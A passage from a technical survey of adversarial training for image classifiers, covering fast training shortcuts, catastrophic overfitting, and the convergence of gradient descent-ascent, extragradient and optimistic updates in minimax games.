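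The perturbation carries over from one repeat to the next, and its last value becomes the starting point for the next batch, even though that batch contains different images. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a variant that instead reuses perturbations from one epoch to the next. A drawback of repeating batches is that the network goes through the whole dataset fewer times. As Shafahi and colleagues raised the number of repeats, m, from 2 to 10, accuracy on clean images fell from 91.5% to 83.9%. Robust accuracy rose from 33.4% to a peak of 46.3% at m = 8.

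Zhang and colleagues shortened the passes themselves. Their method, YOPO, relies on the fact that a perturbation enters the network only through its first layer, $f_0$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\delta \ell=\left(\frac{\partial f_0(x+\delta)}{\partial\delta}\right)^{\!\top}p,\qquad p=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial f_0}.$$

Computing $p$ takes a full forward and backward pass, but the other factor involves only the first layer. YOPO computes $p$, holds it fixed for n attack steps, and repeats this m times. YOPO-5-3 takes 15 attack steps with only five full passes. It also adds up the weight gradients from those passes, whereas PGD training discards them. The approximation is good as long as $p$ changes little over the n steps.

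A simpler approach is to run FGSM from a random starting point. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) moved each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, took one gradient-sign step of 1.25ε, and clipped the total change to the same range. This needs two forward-backward passes per weight update.

The table gives CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 8/255 or its equivalent. The studies used different networks, hardware and test attacks, so only rows from the same study are comparable.

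| Study | Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shafahi and colleagues | PGD, 7 steps | 87.3% | 45.5% | 5,418 |
| | Free, m = 8 | 86.0% | 46.3% | 785 |
| Zhang and colleagues | PGD, 10 steps | 87.3% | 47.0% | 2,713 |
| | Free, m = 8 | 86.3% | 47.0% | 667 |
| | YOPO-5-3 | 86.7% | 48.0% | 476 |
| | YOPO-3-5 | 87.3% | 43.0% | 299 |
| Wong and colleagues | PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |
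| | Free, m = 8 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| | One step, random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |

Only part of YOPO's advantage comes from the first-layer trick. YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as ten-step PGD, but Zhang and colleagues trained it for 40 epochs and the PGD classifier for 105. Per epoch, it was about 2.2 times as fast, as expected from using 5 passes instead of 11. Zhang and colleagues argue that the extra weight gradients help training converge in fewer epochs. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate that effect. When Shafahi and colleagues matched YOPO's wider network and larger batches, free training with m = 10 also reached 48.0%.

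In Wong and colleagues' experiments, one-step training with a random start was nearly six times as fast as seven-step PGD training with the same fast schedule, but 4.6 percentage points less robust. The PGD classifier reached 50.7% robust accuracy, while the one-step classifier matched the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD. These results do not quite support the paper's conclusion that the one-step method is as effective as PGD training.

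Most of the speed-up in that study came from ordinary engineering. On their hardware, the original seven-step PGD code took 4,966 minutes. With a different network, a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and 16-bit arithmetic, seven-step PGD reached 45% robust accuracy in 17.5 minutes. One-step training cut this to 6.3 minutes. Free training took 17.4 minutes, so it was no longer meaningfully faster than PGD. The two methods needed the same total number of forward and backward passes, because PGD ran for 10 epochs with eight pairs of passes per batch, while free training ran for 80 epochs with one pair per batch.

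A one-step defence might look robust only because the test attack is weak, as Hamm and Mehra's did. Wong and colleagues checked for this on MNIST with a method that computes a small network's exact robustness. At a budget of 0.1, they verified the correct answer for 96.8% of images after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training. The method could not handle larger networks, so for those they relied on PGD tests with 50 steps and ten restarts.

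The shortcuts also let smaller research groups train robust classifiers on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Earlier projects had used 53 and 128 graphics processors. Shafahi and colleagues used four for about two days, and Wong and colleagues also used four. At a budget of 2/255, Wong and colleagues' one-step training took 12 hours and reached 43.4% accuracy under attack, compared with 43.3% after 52 hours of free training. The one-step classifier was less accurate on clean images, with 60.9% compared with 64.4%.

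### Replacing the search with a learned attacker

Jiang and colleagues replaced the repeated search with a network that generates the attack. In its stronger versions, the network also receives the loss gradient. Its last layer keeps each output within the budget, so applying the network once requires no projection. The two-step version computes a new gradient before applying the network again, then adds the two outputs and projects the sum back into the budget.

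In the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, Jiang and colleagues took the 47.0% for PGD training from published results. Their CIFAR-100 experiment is a better test because they trained the PGD classifier themselves. Training with ten-step PGD took 1,355 seconds per epoch and gave 22.1% robust accuracy under a 100-step attack. Training with the attack network took 623 seconds per epoch and gave 26.7%, while the two-step version took 825 seconds and gave 29.8%.

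On this evidence, the learned attacker was both faster and better. But the timing suggests a harder comparison, with five-step PGD, which Jiang and colleagues do not report. Training with the single-step attack network took about as long as with five-step PGD, 5.8 times as long as ordinary training. The attack network also brings back the problem of two networks learning from each other, and it depends heavily on its inputs, since the version without gradients left the classifier with almost no robustness. Shafahi and colleagues doubted that such generators could cover the range of images in a dataset like ImageNet.

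### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can collapse, with accuracy under PGD falling to zero within a few epochs while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly. Wong and colleagues named this catastrophic overfitting and suggested that it had caused earlier attempts at FGSM training to fail.

A classifier's clean accuracy does not show whether FGSM training has made it robust. When Wong and colleagues started FGSM from the unaltered image, the classifier got 85.2% of clean images right and none under PGD. A random start with a step of 1.25ε prevented this collapse, but a random start with a step of 2ε did not. The classifier trained with the 2ε step had a clean accuracy of 86.1%, higher than the robust classifier's, but its robust accuracy was also zero.

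Wong and colleagues blamed the narrow range of training attacks. FGSM from the unaltered image changes every pixel by ε, −ε or, where the gradient is zero, not at all, so the defender never trains on the perturbations in between. Suppose the loss at a fraction $t$ of the way along an FGSM step is $0.1+4t(1-t)$. The loss is 1.1 at the halfway point but only 0.1 at the full step, $t=1$, where the defender has little to correct. A PGD attack with smaller steps would find the peak that FGSM's single step misses.

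*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports direct evidence of such curvature. Some one-step attacks produce "abnormal adversarial examples", which lower the loss instead of raising it, and a few of these appear before the collapse. A penalty that discourages them prevented the collapse in the paper's experiments and required almost no extra computation. This suggests that the distortion contributes to the collapse, though a penalty on the loss surface could also help for other reasons.

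Other explanations involve the gradient or the weights. A sign step moves a pixel by the full amount even if its gradient is close to zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces this with a step whose norm adapts to the gradient, using 1.02 times the compute of FGSM training. With a noisy start and a term that encourages consistent predictions, the method had a robust accuracy of 49.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. This was within half a point of the best one-step methods in the same benchmark. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to gradual drift in the weights that does not show up in the training loss. These accounts are compatible, since drifting weights could produce the distorted loss surface on which a one-step attack fails.

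*SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, groups earlier remedies by strategy. Some add randomness, including larger starting noise without the usual clipping. Others adjust the step size, either with reinforcement learning or separately for each image, according to how closely the starting noise matches the gradient direction. Still others start the attack from perturbations saved earlier in training.

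The simplest safeguard is to run a PGD attack periodically on a small batch of training images and stop training when accuracy under the attack drops. Wong and colleagues used this check to save the two failed runs above, but the resulting classifiers reached robust accuracies of only 38.9% and 40.4%, because stopping early gives up the robustness that further training would have added.

### Giving the attacker a different objective

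All these methods assume that the attacker should maximise the training loss. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) argue that this is the wrong target because the measure that matters is classification error, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Gradient methods cannot work with error because it jumps between these values, so both players use a smooth substitute. This is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label.

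Suitably scaled, cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error, so the defender can limit the error by minimising cross-entropy. Maximising it doesn't guarantee that the attacker will increase the error, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

Suppose a network has ten classes and an attacker has two possible attacks. Under attack A, the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. It still answers correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 2.21. Under attack B, it gives the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51, so it answers incorrectly, but the loss is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses A, even though only B causes an error.

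Robey and colleagues therefore give the attacker the margin by which a wrong class $j$ beats the correct class $y$:

$$M_j(\delta)=g_j(x+\delta;u)-g_y(x+\delta;u).$$

If the largest margin over all wrong classes and allowed perturbations is positive, the attack that achieves it causes an error. Otherwise no attack within the budget can. The defender still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked images, so the two players now have different objectives and the game is no longer zero-sum.

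Their algorithm, BETA (short for "best targeted attack"), runs a separate search for each wrong class, taking T projected gradient steps to raise that class's margin. It keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. With ten classes and T = 10, a direct implementation needs 90 pairs of forward and backward passes for the attack and one for the weight update, compared with 11 in total for ordinary ten-step PGD training. With 1,000 classes, it would need almost 10,000.

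Robey and colleagues report that BETA matched AutoAttack in tests of robust CIFAR-10 classifiers. Training against BETA gave about the same robustness as standard adversarial training, but without robust overfitting, a decline in test robustness late in training. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the argument and calls the training results competitive.

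The logical point is sound, but its practical importance depends on how often the two objectives lead to different attacks. With two classes they never do, because cross-entropy is then $\log(1+e^{M})$, which always rises with the margin $M$. With ten classes, results from Shafahi and colleagues suggest that the difference can be small. They attacked five robust CIFAR-10 classifiers with 100-step searches, first using cross-entropy and then the Carlini–Wagner loss, which is also based on the margin. The cross-entropy attack was stronger on all five, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points. However, they did not search separately for each wrong class, so this does not test BETA.

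Changing the attacker's objective also weakens the case for holding the attack fixed when computing the defender's gradient. Danskin's theorem applies when the attacker maximises the same function that the defender minimises. If the attacker maximises the margin instead, a small change in the attack can still change the defender's loss, so the chain-rule term omitted by holding the attack fixed may not be zero. The margin is the right objective for the attacker, but maximising it is still a nonconcave problem, so gradient steps may not reach the maximum.

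### Choosing the attack for the computation available

With a fixed amount of computation, using more attack steps leaves fewer epochs for training. At 391 updates per epoch, 86,020 pairs of forward and backward passes allow 110 epochs with a one-step attack or 20 epochs with a ten-step attack. A developer should first shorten ordinary training as far as possible, because the results from Wong and colleagues suggest that the schedule and arithmetic can matter far more than the attack.

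If only a few minutes of computation are available, as when comparing many designs, one step with a random start is a reasonable choice for small perturbations, but it needs a regular check for collapse. Checking one batch per epoch with a 50-step attack adds about 50 pairs of passes to the 782 that one-step training uses, or roughly 6%. If accuracy under this attack falls while accuracy under FGSM rises, the developer should return to earlier weights and use a smaller step or a larger K.

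For a classifier that people will rely on, seven to ten steps are usually worth the extra training time on CIFAR-10. In experiments by Wong and colleagues, going from one step to seven added less than an hour on one graphics card and raised robust accuracy from 46.1% to 50.7%. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that each further step adds little by then.

Larger perturbations need longer searches. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, PGD can reach the edge of the allowed set from the clean image in four steps. The usual MNIST setting has a budget of 0.3 and steps of 0.01, so PGD needs 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues found that MNIST classifiers trained with 5, 10 and 40 steps had accuracies of 42.4%, 77.0% and 96.6% against a 40-step attack. YOPO-5-10 reached 96.3% with five full passes per batch, so it is a good candidate when the search must be long.

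A learned attacker is harder to recommend as a default because the developer has to design and tune a second network. It should at least beat PGD with the same number of passes, which is about five PGD steps for the single-step version from Jiang and colleagues. BETA's separate search for every class takes a lot of computation to repeat at each weight update, but is much more practical as a test of the finished classifier.

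## Why gradient updates cycle, diverge or crawl

Gradient descent-ascent (GDA) avoids the long search by having the defender and the attacker each take one gradient step at a time. Each step takes little compute, but the players may never converge, even in games small enough to work out by hand, where each player controls only one number.

### The simplest game

Suppose the defender chooses a number $u$, the attacker chooses a number $v$, and the loss is $f(u,v)=uv$. The saddle point is $(0, 0)$, where neither player gains by moving alone because the loss stays at zero as long as the other player stays at zero.

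The gradient is $v$ for the defender and $u$ for the attacker. If both use step size η, simultaneous GDA gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}u_{k+1}\\ v_{k+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\eta\\ \eta&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_k\\ v_k\end{pmatrix}.$$

Squaring the two new values and adding them gives

$$u_{k+1}^2+v_{k+1}^2=(1+\eta^2)(u_k^2+v_k^2).$$

The squared distance from the solution therefore grows by a factor of $1+\eta^2$ at every step, wherever the players start. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step, which compounds to about 145-fold over 1,000 steps.

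The eigenvalues of the matrix, $1\pm i\eta$, lead to the same conclusion. Repeatedly multiplying a point by a two-by-two matrix with complex eigenvalues turns the point around the origin, and the magnitude of the eigenvalues determines whether it moves outward or inward. Here the magnitude is $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, which is always above 1, so the point moves outward.

In alternating GDA the attacker responds to the defender's new value. The matrix and its eigenvalues become

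$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-\eta\\ \eta&1-\eta^2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=1-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\pm i\eta\sqrt{1-\frac{\eta^2}{4}}.$$

For any step size below 2, the magnitude is exactly 1, so the players neither diverge nor converge. Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) found a quantity that alternating updates preserve in games of this kind (*Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*). In this game it is $u^2+v^2-\eta uv$, which keeps the players on an ellipse. If they start at (1, 0) with η = 0.1, their distance from the solution stays between 0.976 and 1.026.

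Bailey and colleagues also explain the divergence geometrically. Players who moved continuously would travel around a circle centred on the solution. A simultaneous step follows the tangent to that circle, so it ends slightly outside. Smaller steps follow the circle more closely. At η = 0.1, a full turn takes 63 steps and increases the distance from the solution by 37%, while at η = 0.01 it takes 628 steps and increases the distance by 3%. Even infinitely small steps would only keep the players on the circle, without bringing them closer to the solution.

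A perturbation budget doesn't make the updates converge either. If $v$ has to stay between −1 and 1, simultaneous updates no longer diverge, but they settle into a cycle in which $u$ swings between values slightly below −1 and slightly above 1.

### Damping and the cost of small steps

In many games, each player also has a reason not to move too far. We can add this to the example with two squared terms:

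$$f(u,v)=\frac{\mu}{2}u^2+b\,uv-\frac{\mu}{2}v^2.$$

The number μ is the damping, which pulls each player back towards zero, and $b$ measures how strongly each player's choice affects the other's gradient. The eigenvalues of the simultaneous update are now $1-\eta\mu\pm i\eta b$, and at each step the squared distance changes by the factor

$$(1-\eta\mu)^2+\eta^2b^2=1-2\eta\mu+\eta^2(\mu^2+b^2).$$

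The players converge only if this factor is below 1, which requires

$$\eta<\frac{2\mu}{\mu^2+b^2}.$$

Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017), in *The Numerics of GANs*, derived a general version of this limit for games with many variables. The best step size is half the limit, where the factor equals $b^2/(\mu^2+b^2)$. Reducing the distance by a factor of $R$ then takes

$$n=\frac{2\ln R}{\ln(1+\mu^2/b^2)}\approx 2\left(\frac{b}{\mu}\right)^2\ln R$$

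steps. For μ = 0.1 and $b$ = 1, the largest stable step size is 0.198 and the best is 0.099, at which a 1,000-fold reduction takes about 1,389 steps. If μ is only 0.05, it takes about 5,530. Without any interaction ($b$ = 0), each player could use a step size of 1/μ and arrive in one step.

Reducing the step size is a poor remedy for divergence because it also slows convergence. The inward pull in the factor, $2\eta\mu$, is proportional to the step size, while the outward error, $\eta^2(\mu^2+b^2)$, is proportional to its square. A small enough step therefore always makes the pull stronger than the error, but it also weakens the pull. The table gives the approximate number of steps needed for a 1,000-fold reduction with $\mu = 0.1$ and $b = 1$.

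| Step size | Simultaneous GDA | Alternating GDA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7,270 | 6,900 |
| 0.099 | 1,389 | 694 |
| 0.3 | Diverges | 227 |
| 0.5 | Diverges | 135 |

Alternating updates do much better here because their eigenvalues have magnitude $1-\eta\mu$ at all four step sizes. The interaction $b$ still limits how large $\eta$ can be, but it no longer adds an outward error. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version for games in which both players have damping. Let κ be the ratio of the strongest curvature or interaction to the weakest damping, so κ is 10 in this example. Near the solution, the number of steps needed is proportional to κ² for simultaneous GDA and to κ for alternating GDA.

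The choice between simultaneous and alternating updates matters for methods such as "free" adversarial training, which updates both players from one backward pass. Alternating updates would need a second pass per step, but when the interaction is strong they can reduce the number of steps by far more than a factor of two.

Zhang and colleagues proved that both versions of GDA converge even if only the attacker has damping, provided the interaction between the players is not degenerate. In the example, removing the defender's damping increases the best-case step count for simultaneous GDA from 1,389 to about 5,500.

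### What rotation means

To define rotation in larger games, we reverse the sign of the attacker's gradient, join it to the defender's in one vector, and differentiate that vector with respect to all the variables. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix describe the motion near a solution. In the damped game they are $\mu\pm ib$. The real part, $\mu$, measures attraction towards the solution, and the imaginary part, $b$, measures rotation around it. *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Berard, Gidel and colleagues, 2019) uses these definitions.

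Ordinary training does not produce this rotation because it follows the gradient of a single function, whose matrix of second derivatives is symmetric and therefore has only real eigenvalues. In a minimax game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the interaction terms have opposite signs. The corresponding matrix is then asymmetric and can have complex eigenvalues, which produce the rotation.

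### Noise from minibatches

Neural networks train on minibatches, small random samples of the data, so both players receive noisy gradients. Suppose the noise in each player's gradient has mean zero and standard deviation $s$. In the damped game, the average squared distance under simultaneous GDA then levels off at

$$\frac{2\eta s^2}{2\mu-\eta(\mu^2+b^2)}.$$

With gradient noise $s$ = 0.1, damping μ = 0.1 and coupling $b$ = 1, the players stall at a typical distance from the equilibrium of 0.14 for step size η = 0.099 and 0.03 for η = 0.01. The smaller step makes the approach about five times slower. Without damping, the updates don't shrink the displacements caused by noise, so even alternating updates drift outward.

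The players can also interact more strongly in some minibatches than in others. Suppose $b$ is 0 in half of the minibatches and 2 in the other half. Its average is still 1, but the average of $b^2$ rises from 1 to 2, and the largest step size at which the average squared distance shrinks falls from 0.198 to 0.0995. GDA may therefore diverge on minibatches with a step size that works on the full dataset. *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient* (2019) proves that even extragradient, a corrected form of GDA, can converge on a simple game with full gradients and diverge with minibatch gradients.

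In more complicated games, noisy updates can also get stuck in a loop. *SDEs for Minimax Optimization* (Monzio Compagnoni, Orvieto and colleagues, 2024) models minibatch GDA as continuous motion with random noise. On one of its test functions, both the algorithm and the model ended up in a limit cycle, a closed path that they kept following.

### Unequal learning rates

Simultaneous updates diverge in the game $uv$ even if the players use different step sizes. With step sizes α and β, the eigenvalues of the update are $1\pm i\sqrt{\alpha\beta}$, whose magnitude is always above 1. But in other games, unequal step sizes can determine whether the updates converge. One such game is the earlier example $f(u,v)=-u^2+5uv-v^2$, in which the origin is a minimax point but not a saddle point.

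Let the attacker's step size be τ times the defender's. While the players rotate, the real part of the eigenvalues, measured relative to the attacker's step size, is $1-1/\tau$. When the step sizes are equal, the real part is zero, so simultaneous GDA diverges as it does in the game $uv$. With τ = 5 it is 0.8, and GDA converges if the attacker's step size is below about 0.38. Once τ exceeds about 23, the eigenvalues are real and the players stop rotating. The attacker then adapts so quickly that the defender is nearly descending the worst-case loss, $21u^2/4$.

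*Gradient Descent-Ascent Provably Converges to Strict Local Minmax Equilibria* (2020) proves that a finite ratio is enough for convergence near such points, and extends the result to noisy gradients. But the ratio may have to be large. According to *On Convergence of Gradient Descent Ascent* (2022), a ratio proportional to κ is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. Chae, Kim and Kim (2023) point out in *Is There a First-Order Method that Only Converges to Local Minimax Optima?* that such results for GDA cover only strict minimax points, where the loss curves downward in every direction available to the attacker. An attack network may not meet this condition, because different weights can produce the same attacks, leaving the loss flat in some directions.

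### When robust training becomes a two-player game

In adversarial training with a fresh, thorough search, the attacker has no stored position to rotate. In the damped game, the attacker's best reply to $u$ is $v=bu/\mu$, and the worst-case loss is

$$\frac{\mu^2+b^2}{2\mu}\,u^2.$$

The defender now has an ordinary minimisation problem. With μ = 0.1 and $b$ = 1, one step of size 0.099 reaches the solution exactly, whereas simultaneous GDA needs 1,389 steps of the same size to reduce the distance to the solution 1,000-fold. This comparison favours the best-reply method because it leaves out the computation needed to find the best reply. But a longer search for that reply removes the rotation as well as improving the attack.

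Training with PGD is close to this nested problem when the search for attacks is good. The defender holds the attack fixed and takes a small step, which Danskin's theorem justifies under the conditions given earlier. Some fluctuation remains because the best attack can change abruptly. For example, in the game $uv$ with $v$ between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is $|u|$. The defender moves towards zero by η at each step and then oscillates around it, but here a smaller step size brings the defender closer to the solution.

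*How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2024) notes that robust test accuracy can fall late in training, often just after the learning rate is cut, while the robust training loss continues to improve. Cycling would normally disturb the training loss too, so the decline looks more like overfitting than a failure to solve the minimax game. The paper accordingly treats adversarial training as the motion of one player's weights under noise.

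The two-player description fits attack networks much better because they keep their weights between updates. Rotation could therefore explain some of the difficulty of training against them, although neither Hamm and Mehra nor Jiang and colleagues measured rotation.

Methods that reuse perturbations fall in between. "Free" training with m = 8 makes eight updates on each batch, which leaves little time for a cycle to develop around any one image. Saving each image's perturbation until the next epoch lets the attacker build on earlier steps for longer, but the defender makes hundreds of updates before that perturbation is used again.

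Weak attacks cause a different problem. FGSM starts afresh for each image, but the defender no longer follows the gradient of the worst-case loss. Consider $f(u,v)=-u^2+5uv-v^2$ again, with an attacker who starts at $v=0$ and stops before reaching the best reply, $5u/2$. The defender's gradient is $-2u+5v$, so gradient descent moves the defender towards the minimax point if the attacker covers more than 16% of the distance to the best reply, and away from it if the attacker covers less. Catastrophic overfitting is a more complicated version of the same failure, in which the defender moves to weights where the short search no longer finds damaging perturbations.

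### Retraining completely after each attack

Training may not converge, even with a perfect attacker, if the defender responds too strongly. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) analyses a game in which the attacker finds the worst perturbation for the current classifier, then the defender finds the best classifier for the perturbed data.

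Balcan and colleagues use a linear classifier that predicts a label $y$ of +1 or −1. Given the label, the features are independent, and feature $i$ has mean $a_iy$. The attacker can shift every feature by up to ε. They call a feature non-robust if $|a_i|\le\varepsilon$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average relation to the label. The defender minimises the hinge loss, which penalises wrong or insufficiently confident answers, plus a penalty on large weights.

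If a feature has mean $0.01y$ and the classifier gives it a positive weight, an attacker with a budget of 0.02 shifts the mean to $-0.01y$. The defender retrains and gives the feature a negative weight, so the attacker shifts the original feature the other way, to a mean of $0.03y$. The next classifier gives it a positive weight again. Balcan and colleagues proved that the weight on a non-robust feature never keeps the same sign from one round to the next, although it may become zero.

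To rule out convergence, they also had to show that the classifier keeps relying on such features. Their example has one robust feature that matches the label with probability $p$, and many weak features with positive means below half the budget. If the weak features have bounded variance, and both their number and the weight penalty are large enough, the classifier's weights never converge.

The same game does have a saddle point, and every saddle point has the same classifier, which gives no weight to non-robust features. There, the attacker uses only part of the budget on a non-robust feature, shifting it by exactly its mean so that it carries no average information about the label. If the attacker always shifts by the full budget, the feature becomes informative again with the opposite sign, and the defender exploits it in the next round.

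Balcan and colleagues compared alternating training with direct minimisation of the worst-case loss, which has an exact formula for linear classifiers. Their artificial dataset had one feature that was correct 70% of the time and about 2,000 weak ones with mean $0.01y$. At a perturbation budget of 0.02, alternating training produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimisation reached 70% on both. On MNIST, using only the digits 0 and 1 and a budget of 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for direct minimisation.

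In those MNIST experiments the defender took five gradient steps per round. When Balcan and colleagues reduced this to one, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Compared with one step, alternating training lost about 10 percentage points with two steps and almost 20 with three. The one-step result, which they found surprising, follows from the formulas, because for a linear classifier both methods then compute the same gradient unless a weight is exactly zero. Alternating training does worse with more steps because the defender takes the extra ones against an attack that is already out of date.

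Standard PGD training recomputes the attack before every weight update, so this result is not strong evidence against it. It applies more directly to repeated full retraining, such as Hamm and Mehra's 80 rounds. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) objects that game-theoretic analyses of this kind cover only toy models with fixed players, but it describes a similar process in deep networks. It argues that these networks memorise non-robust features after the learning rate drops and then lose robustness on test data.

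### Measurements in deep networks

The clearest measurements of rotation come from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which both players keep their weights from one update to the next. Mescheder and colleagues trained a small GAN to reproduce eight clusters of points. Near the solution, most eigenvalues were very close to the imaginary axis, which means that the updates rotate strongly around the solution and are only weakly attracted to it. With simultaneous updates, the generator's output jumped between the clusters and training did not converge.

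Berard and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in GANs trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They drew a straight line from the initial weights to the best weights found in training and, at points along it, measured the angle between the line and the players' combined gradient. The cosine of this angle switches sign at the solution under pure attraction, while under pure rotation it is near zero along most of the line, with a bump close to the solution. They found a mixture of the two patterns on both datasets, and many eigenvalues had large imaginary parts.

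Most of the trained GANs were at or near stable points, so rotation had not prevented them from settling. However, these points were not local saddle points, because the generator could still have lowered its loss with the discriminator held fixed. The GANs produced good images anyway, which led Berard and colleagues to question whether training needs to reach a Nash equilibrium.

There appear to be no comparable measurements for robust classifiers. A classifier trained against an attack network would be the natural first case to measure, since the angle test requires only the two players' gradients.

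## Update rules designed to converge

An attack network keeps its weights between steps, so gradient descent-ascent (GDA) can circle a solution without reaching it. Researchers have proposed many update rules that move training towards the solution. Most of the evidence for these rules comes from small games and generative adversarial networks (GANs), with much less from robust classifiers.

We can compare the rules by hand on two games from the previous section: $f(u,v)=uv$, whose solution is (0, 0), and the damped game with μ = 0.1 and $b$ = 1. We write $w=(u,v)$ for both players' variables and $F(w)=(\nabla_u f,-\nabla_v f)$ for their gradients, with the attacker's sign reversed. Simultaneous GDA is then $w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta F(w_k)$.

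### Extragradient

The extragradient method, which Korpelevich published in 1976, computes two gradients per update:

$$w_{k+1/2}=w_k-\eta F(w_k),\qquad w_{k+1}=w_k-\eta F(w_{k+1/2}).$$

The first step is only a trial. Both players then return to where they were and move using the gradients from the trial position.

Suppose they start the game $uv$ at (1, 0) with η = 0.5. The trial step takes them to (1, 0.5), which is where simultaneous GDA would leave them, further from the solution than before. The gradients there send them from (1, 0) to (0.75, 0.5) instead, and the squared distance from the solution falls from 1 to 0.8125. For any starting point and step size, the update is

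$$u_{k+1}=(1-\eta^2)u_k-\eta v_k,\qquad v_{k+1}=\eta u_k+(1-\eta^2)v_k.$$

When we square both lines and add them, the cross terms cancel and the squared distance changes by the factor

$$(1-\eta^2)^2+\eta^2=1-\eta^2+\eta^4.$$

This is below 1 for every step size below 1. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) proves the result and explains it by comparison with an implicit step, in which each player uses the gradient at the position they are about to reach. Implicit steps converge on this game for any step size, but each one requires solving an equation. The trial position is an estimate of the position they need that takes little computation.

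In the damped game, the factor is the squared magnitude of $1-z+z^2$, where $z=\eta(\mu+ib)$. With η = 0.5, $z$ is 0.05 + 0.5i, $1-z+z^2$ is 0.7025 − 0.45i, and the factor is 0.696. Reducing the distance 1,000-fold takes about 39 steps, or 78 gradient evaluations per player. Simultaneous GDA diverges at η = 0.5 and needs 1,389 steps for the same reduction at its best step size.

Alternating GDA comes closer to extragradient's speed. It takes 135 steps at η = 0.5, but it remains stable at larger step sizes and takes only about 43 at η = 1.5. Extragradient does best at about η = 0.81, where it takes 22 steps and 44 gradient evaluations per player. At these step sizes, the two methods need about the same number of gradient evaluations, but extragradient needs fewer passes through a network. One backward pass can supply both players' gradients at the same position, while alternating GDA needs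 a separate pass for each player. Without damping, alternating GDA never converges.

Extragradient also has to store a copy of the starting position while it computes the trial step. As the previous section noted, it can still diverge with minibatch gradients.

*RAMPAGE* (2026) compares extragradient with a randomised variant by adversarially training a logistic regression model on breast cancer data, with a penalty on the size of each perturbation. The worst perturbation of a linear model points along its weights, so the attacker only has to find one number per example. The task is therefore a reasonable check of a solver, but it is much easier than attacking a deep network.

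### Optimistic updates

Extragradient throws away the trial gradient after using it once. Gidel and colleagues avoid computing it by taking the trial step with the gradient stored from the previous trial position. Without limits on the players' variables, this is equivalent to the optimistic method:

$$w_{k+1}=w_k-2\eta F(w_k)+\eta F(w_{k-1}).$$

We can also write the step as $-\eta\,[F(w_k)+(F(w_k)-F(w_{k-1}))]$. The sum in brackets is a prediction of the next gradient, based on the assumption that the gradient will change by as much as it did last time. Each step requires one new gradient per player and memory for the old one.

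In the game $uv$, for step sizes up to 0.5, the squared distance eventually shrinks by a factor of

$$\tfrac12\big(1+\sqrt{1-4\eta^2}\big)$$

per step. At η = 0.1 this is 0.9899, almost the same as extragradient's 0.9901, for half the gradient evaluations. In the damped game with η = 0.5, a 1,000-fold reduction takes about 23 evaluations per player instead of 78. The drawback is a lower limit on the step size. On $uv$ the optimistic method stops converging at about 0.58, whereas extragradient converges up to 1.

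*Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proved that the players' final positions, not only their average positions, end up close to a solution in games of this type. *Interaction Matters* (2018) then proved exponential convergence with a fixed step size.

The experiments on neural networks used GANs. Gidel and colleagues combined extrapolation and averaging with standard optimisers and reported scores 4–6% better than earlier published results on CIFAR-10. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) added an extragradient step to Adam, an optimiser that scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients. Image quality stayed steady with the added step, but without it quality dropped noticeably as training went on. These experiments suggest the corrections are useful in large networks, but image quality is weak evidence of robustness to attack.

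### Different learning rates

The simplest change to GDA is to give the players separate step sizes, α for the defender and β for the attacker. It needs no extra gradients or memory.

In the damped game the attacker's best reply to $u$ is $v=10u$, and a step size of β = 10 reaches it in a single step. If the defender uses α = 0.025 and the players start at (1, 0), simultaneous updates bring $u$ below 0.001 in 14 steps. Simultaneous GDA with its best equal step sizes needs a hundred times as many. But choosing β this way requires knowing μ, the curvature of the attacker's problem. An attack network has many directions with different curvatures, and a step size that suits the flat ones may be unstable along the steep ones.

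Unequal rates can also reach some solutions that extragradient cannot. Take

$$f(u,v)=-2u^2+5uv-v^2.$$

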